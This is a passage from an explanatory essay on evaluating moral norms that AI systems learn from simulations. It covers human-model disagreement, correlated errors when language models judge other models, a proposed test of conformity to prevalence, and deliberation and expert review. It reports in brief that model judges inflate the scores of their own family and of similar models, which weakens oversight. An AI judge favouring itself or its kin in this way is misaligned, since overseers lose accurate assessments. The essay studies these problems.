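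For some questions, the people and models also chose a reason from a list. In one case, somebody says they needn't pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong", apparently because of the theft. Across the questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

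People also differ in their reasons. When they could choose several moral principles for everyday wrongs, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, two people's choices overlapped by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between a person and a model was not much lower, at 0.35. The models' choices were much more alike, with an overlap of 0.69 among the leading three. Different reasons can lead to different verdicts in a new case, as with the two assistants that skip the tip at the station.

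In another question, a seller says he deserves his customer's recommendation because he sold the man a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable and the leading models didn't. The benchmark counts the models as wrong, but a careful person could side with them, and the benchmark can't decide who is right. Machidon and colleagues say that the majority label is only a point of comparison. Their five labellers also shared a broadly Central European background.

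Developers can instead show people the learned norm, or behaviour that follows it, and ask whether they approve. The wording of the question determines what the answers measure. Stable Alignment's human raters used the same criteria as its simulated raters, and CRSEC's evaluators didn't judge whether its norms were good.

Ratings also depend on what the raters know about other people's opinions. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people judged everyday moral dilemmas. Some learned how divided other people were, how certain each side was, or both, but none saw an argument. This information made people more likely to strengthen or weaken their judgments. A rater who watches a simulated office in which eleven characters approve of something gets similar information, so raters should see the conduct without the characters' reactions.

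### When models judge models

Language models are much cheaper than human raters, so developers often use them to evaluate other models. This becomes circular when the same family of models plays the characters, rates their conduct and then evaluates the learned norm.

Suppose the model family has learned to treat chores as a normal part of an internship. The simulated intern cheerfully washes everybody's cups, the rater gives the scene a 6 out of 7, and the evaluator calls the norm correct. All three results come from the same assumption, so they are not independent evidence. If each stage had a 20% chance of missing the unfairness, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors were independent, but in 20% if they shared the blind spot completely.

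Using a different company's model as the evaluator is of limited help, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

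Shared errors distort a judge's marks. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and we mark other models by whether they agree with it:

| Model being marked | Truly right | Right answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge shares | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker: wrong on the judge's 20 and on 20 others | 60 | 60 | 12 (60% of 20) | 72 |
| Stronger: wrong on only 10 of the judge's 20 | 90 | 80 | 6 (60% of 10) | 86 |

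The weaker model gains 12 points and the stronger one loses 4, because the judge marks down the stronger model's correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in real evaluations, where judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own family. They could measure the distortion because the questions had known answers. Moral questions don't, so nobody could calculate the second column of the table for them.

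*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

Newer judges have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models score essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns only probabilities, unlike a language model that reasons first. Yet when Jev was most confidently wrong, three recent language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors. "Wrong" means different from the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions, so some of the shared errors may not be real errors. The tasks also weren't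 specifically moral.

For moral norms, *UDHRBench* (2026) uses human rights as the standard. Each model agreed well with human annotators about which answers violated those rights, but slightly less well when judging its own answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also agreed with one another more than with Fanar, an Arabic-centred model from Qatar. The three may share a standard that Fanar lacks, or Fanar may just be a weaker judge.

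Language-model judges are more dependable for comparisons than for absolute scores. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests that would shift power, and compared the results from two judges. On answers in seven languages other than English, one judge counted 19.8% as refusals and the other 15.6%. But in 71 of 75 comparisons, the judges agreed on whether a changed version of the test produced more or fewer refusals than the English original. Recognising a refusal is easier than recognising an injustice, though, and two judges can agree on a direction because they share a bias.

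### A test of prevalence

Some moral errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a model condemns an act when "he" does it and excuses the same act when "she" does, one of the verdicts must be wrong. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, differing only in gender or pronoun, and found biases that six families of models shared.

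A developer could use the same method to find out whether a program has mistaken what is common for what is right. Nobody seems to have run this test on norms learned from simulations, so what follows is a proposal:

1. Write a scene in which a worker does something, and state the harm, the worker's reasons and whether the people affected agreed to it.
2. Make versions in which 1, 4, 8 or 11 of the twelve workers do it, and change nothing else.
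3. Train a fresh copy of the program on each version, then ask "Do people here do this?" and "Is it right to do this?"
4. Repeat this with many scenes and wordings, and compare the answers across the versions.

The two questions follow *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which asked models separately whether it is right to report someone and whether people do report. The answer to the first question in step 3 should follow the numbers. If it doesn't, the program hasn't noticed them, and a steady moral verdict means little. Whether the second answer should change depends on the norm:

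| Act | Should the moral verdict change with the numbers? |
|---|---|
| Putting clean cups on the right-hand shelf | Yes, because the only reason to use a particular shelf is that colleagues look there |
| Leaving a cup in a shared sink | Perhaps, because more cups make more mess |
| Leaving a cup in one of twelve separate kitchens | No, because each sink holds one cup whatever happens elsewhere |
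| Mocking the intern's stammer | No |
| Faking a safety test | No |

The middle rows show that it is hard to keep the harm fixed, because adding offenders often adds harm. The developer has to separate the two, here by giving each worker a kitchen.

The number of people who do something can also be evidence about facts. If a scene doesn't say whether a cleaning fluid is poisonous, seeing eleven workers pour it down the drain is some reason to think it safe, and a program could sensibly judge a twelfth more mildly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes this use of others' judgments as information from conformity under social pressure. Stating the harm in every version of the scene removes most of the informational influence.

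The test needs many runs because moral verdicts are already unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a story from another perspective reversed more than a fifth of verdicts. If a program condemned the mockery in 90% of runs with one offender and in 80% of runs with eleven, a developer would need about 200 independent runs of each version to detect the difference reliably.

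Related experiments suggest that some programs would fail. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated an experiment on negligence with language models in place of people. The models' judgments, like people's, depended more on whether somebody had acted as others do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The law limits how far common practice can excuse someone. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote of precautions so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Common practice can still be useful evidence of which precautions are feasible, so a model that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

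*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false statements that most people favoured a wrong answer, and even the strongest reasoning model tested became much less accurate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model never contributed to a common fund on its own, but always did in a group with four cooperative models and an elected manager. That experiment varied the agent's companions, but it measured conduct and not moral verdicts.

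People might not pass every version of this test either. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* describes an experiment in which participants found behaviour more acceptable when more different people did it. The effect was clear only for morally neutral behaviour, which is roughly where the number of people doing something should affect how acceptable it is. A program trained to match human ratings might inherit this pattern or exaggerate it.

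A norm can pass the test and still be wrong. A program would pass if it always judged that interns should wash everybody's cups, whether one office requires it or all of them do. The test detects only verdicts that depend on how common a practice is when they shouldn't.

A related test would keep the numbers fixed and change the reason. If a program condemns leaving cups because colleagues have to wash them, it should condemn this less when the scene includes a paid cleaner. This test gives better evidence than the program's own explanation, which may not have influenced the verdict. Wynn and colleagues similarly recommend that a program learning from sanctions ask whether the group would still have rejected a message if it had lacked a particular feature.

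### Deliberation and expert review

People affected by a norm know things that no simulated scene contains. The real intern might point out that the washing-up happens while everyone else meets clients, so the chore takes away experience as well as time. Colleagues who hadn't thought of that might change their minds, for a reason that others can examine.

Participants might also change their minds because they see that they are outnumbered. The experiment with 2,159 people showed that information about others' opinions can shift moral judgments without any argument. An intern who needs a reference may say nothing. Organisers can reduce these problems by collecting private written judgments before and after the discussion, asking for reasons, and not announcing how many people are on each side.

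The procedure can also affect the outcome. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a classic study in which jurors were less likely to convict if, before deliberating, they had estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. Arbel notes that jury selection and the tactics of opposing lawyers can distort the community standards that juries are supposed to bring into court.

Simulated deliberation would be cheaper, but it would bring back the circularity. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed moral dilemmas in groups, then privately rated how acceptable a decision was. The groups were more utilitarian than single models, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total benefit. If a developer used such a group to check the rule about the intern, none of the participants would have to wash the cups, and the discussion might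 favour the eleven workers who save time.

Experts are most useful for checking the parts of an argument. A safety engineer can say what might happen if a product whose test was faked goes on sale. A philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows and whether the same principle would have unacceptable results in other cases. A lawyer may notice that the office's rule breaks the intern's contract.

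Experts on the final moral verdict are harder to identify. No exam certifies that someone is usually right about morality, and experts may know little about the lives they are judging. Critics of the law's "reasonable person" standard complain that this imagined person tends to resemble the judge.

For that reason, Arbel suggests that judges use models' predictions of ordinary opinion the way they use a dictionary. A judge could depart from the prediction but would have to explain why. Reviewers could treat a norm learned from a simulation the same way, provided they also had to give reasons for accepting it. If they accepted "The intern washes everybody's cups", they would have to defend it in terms the intern could read and answer.
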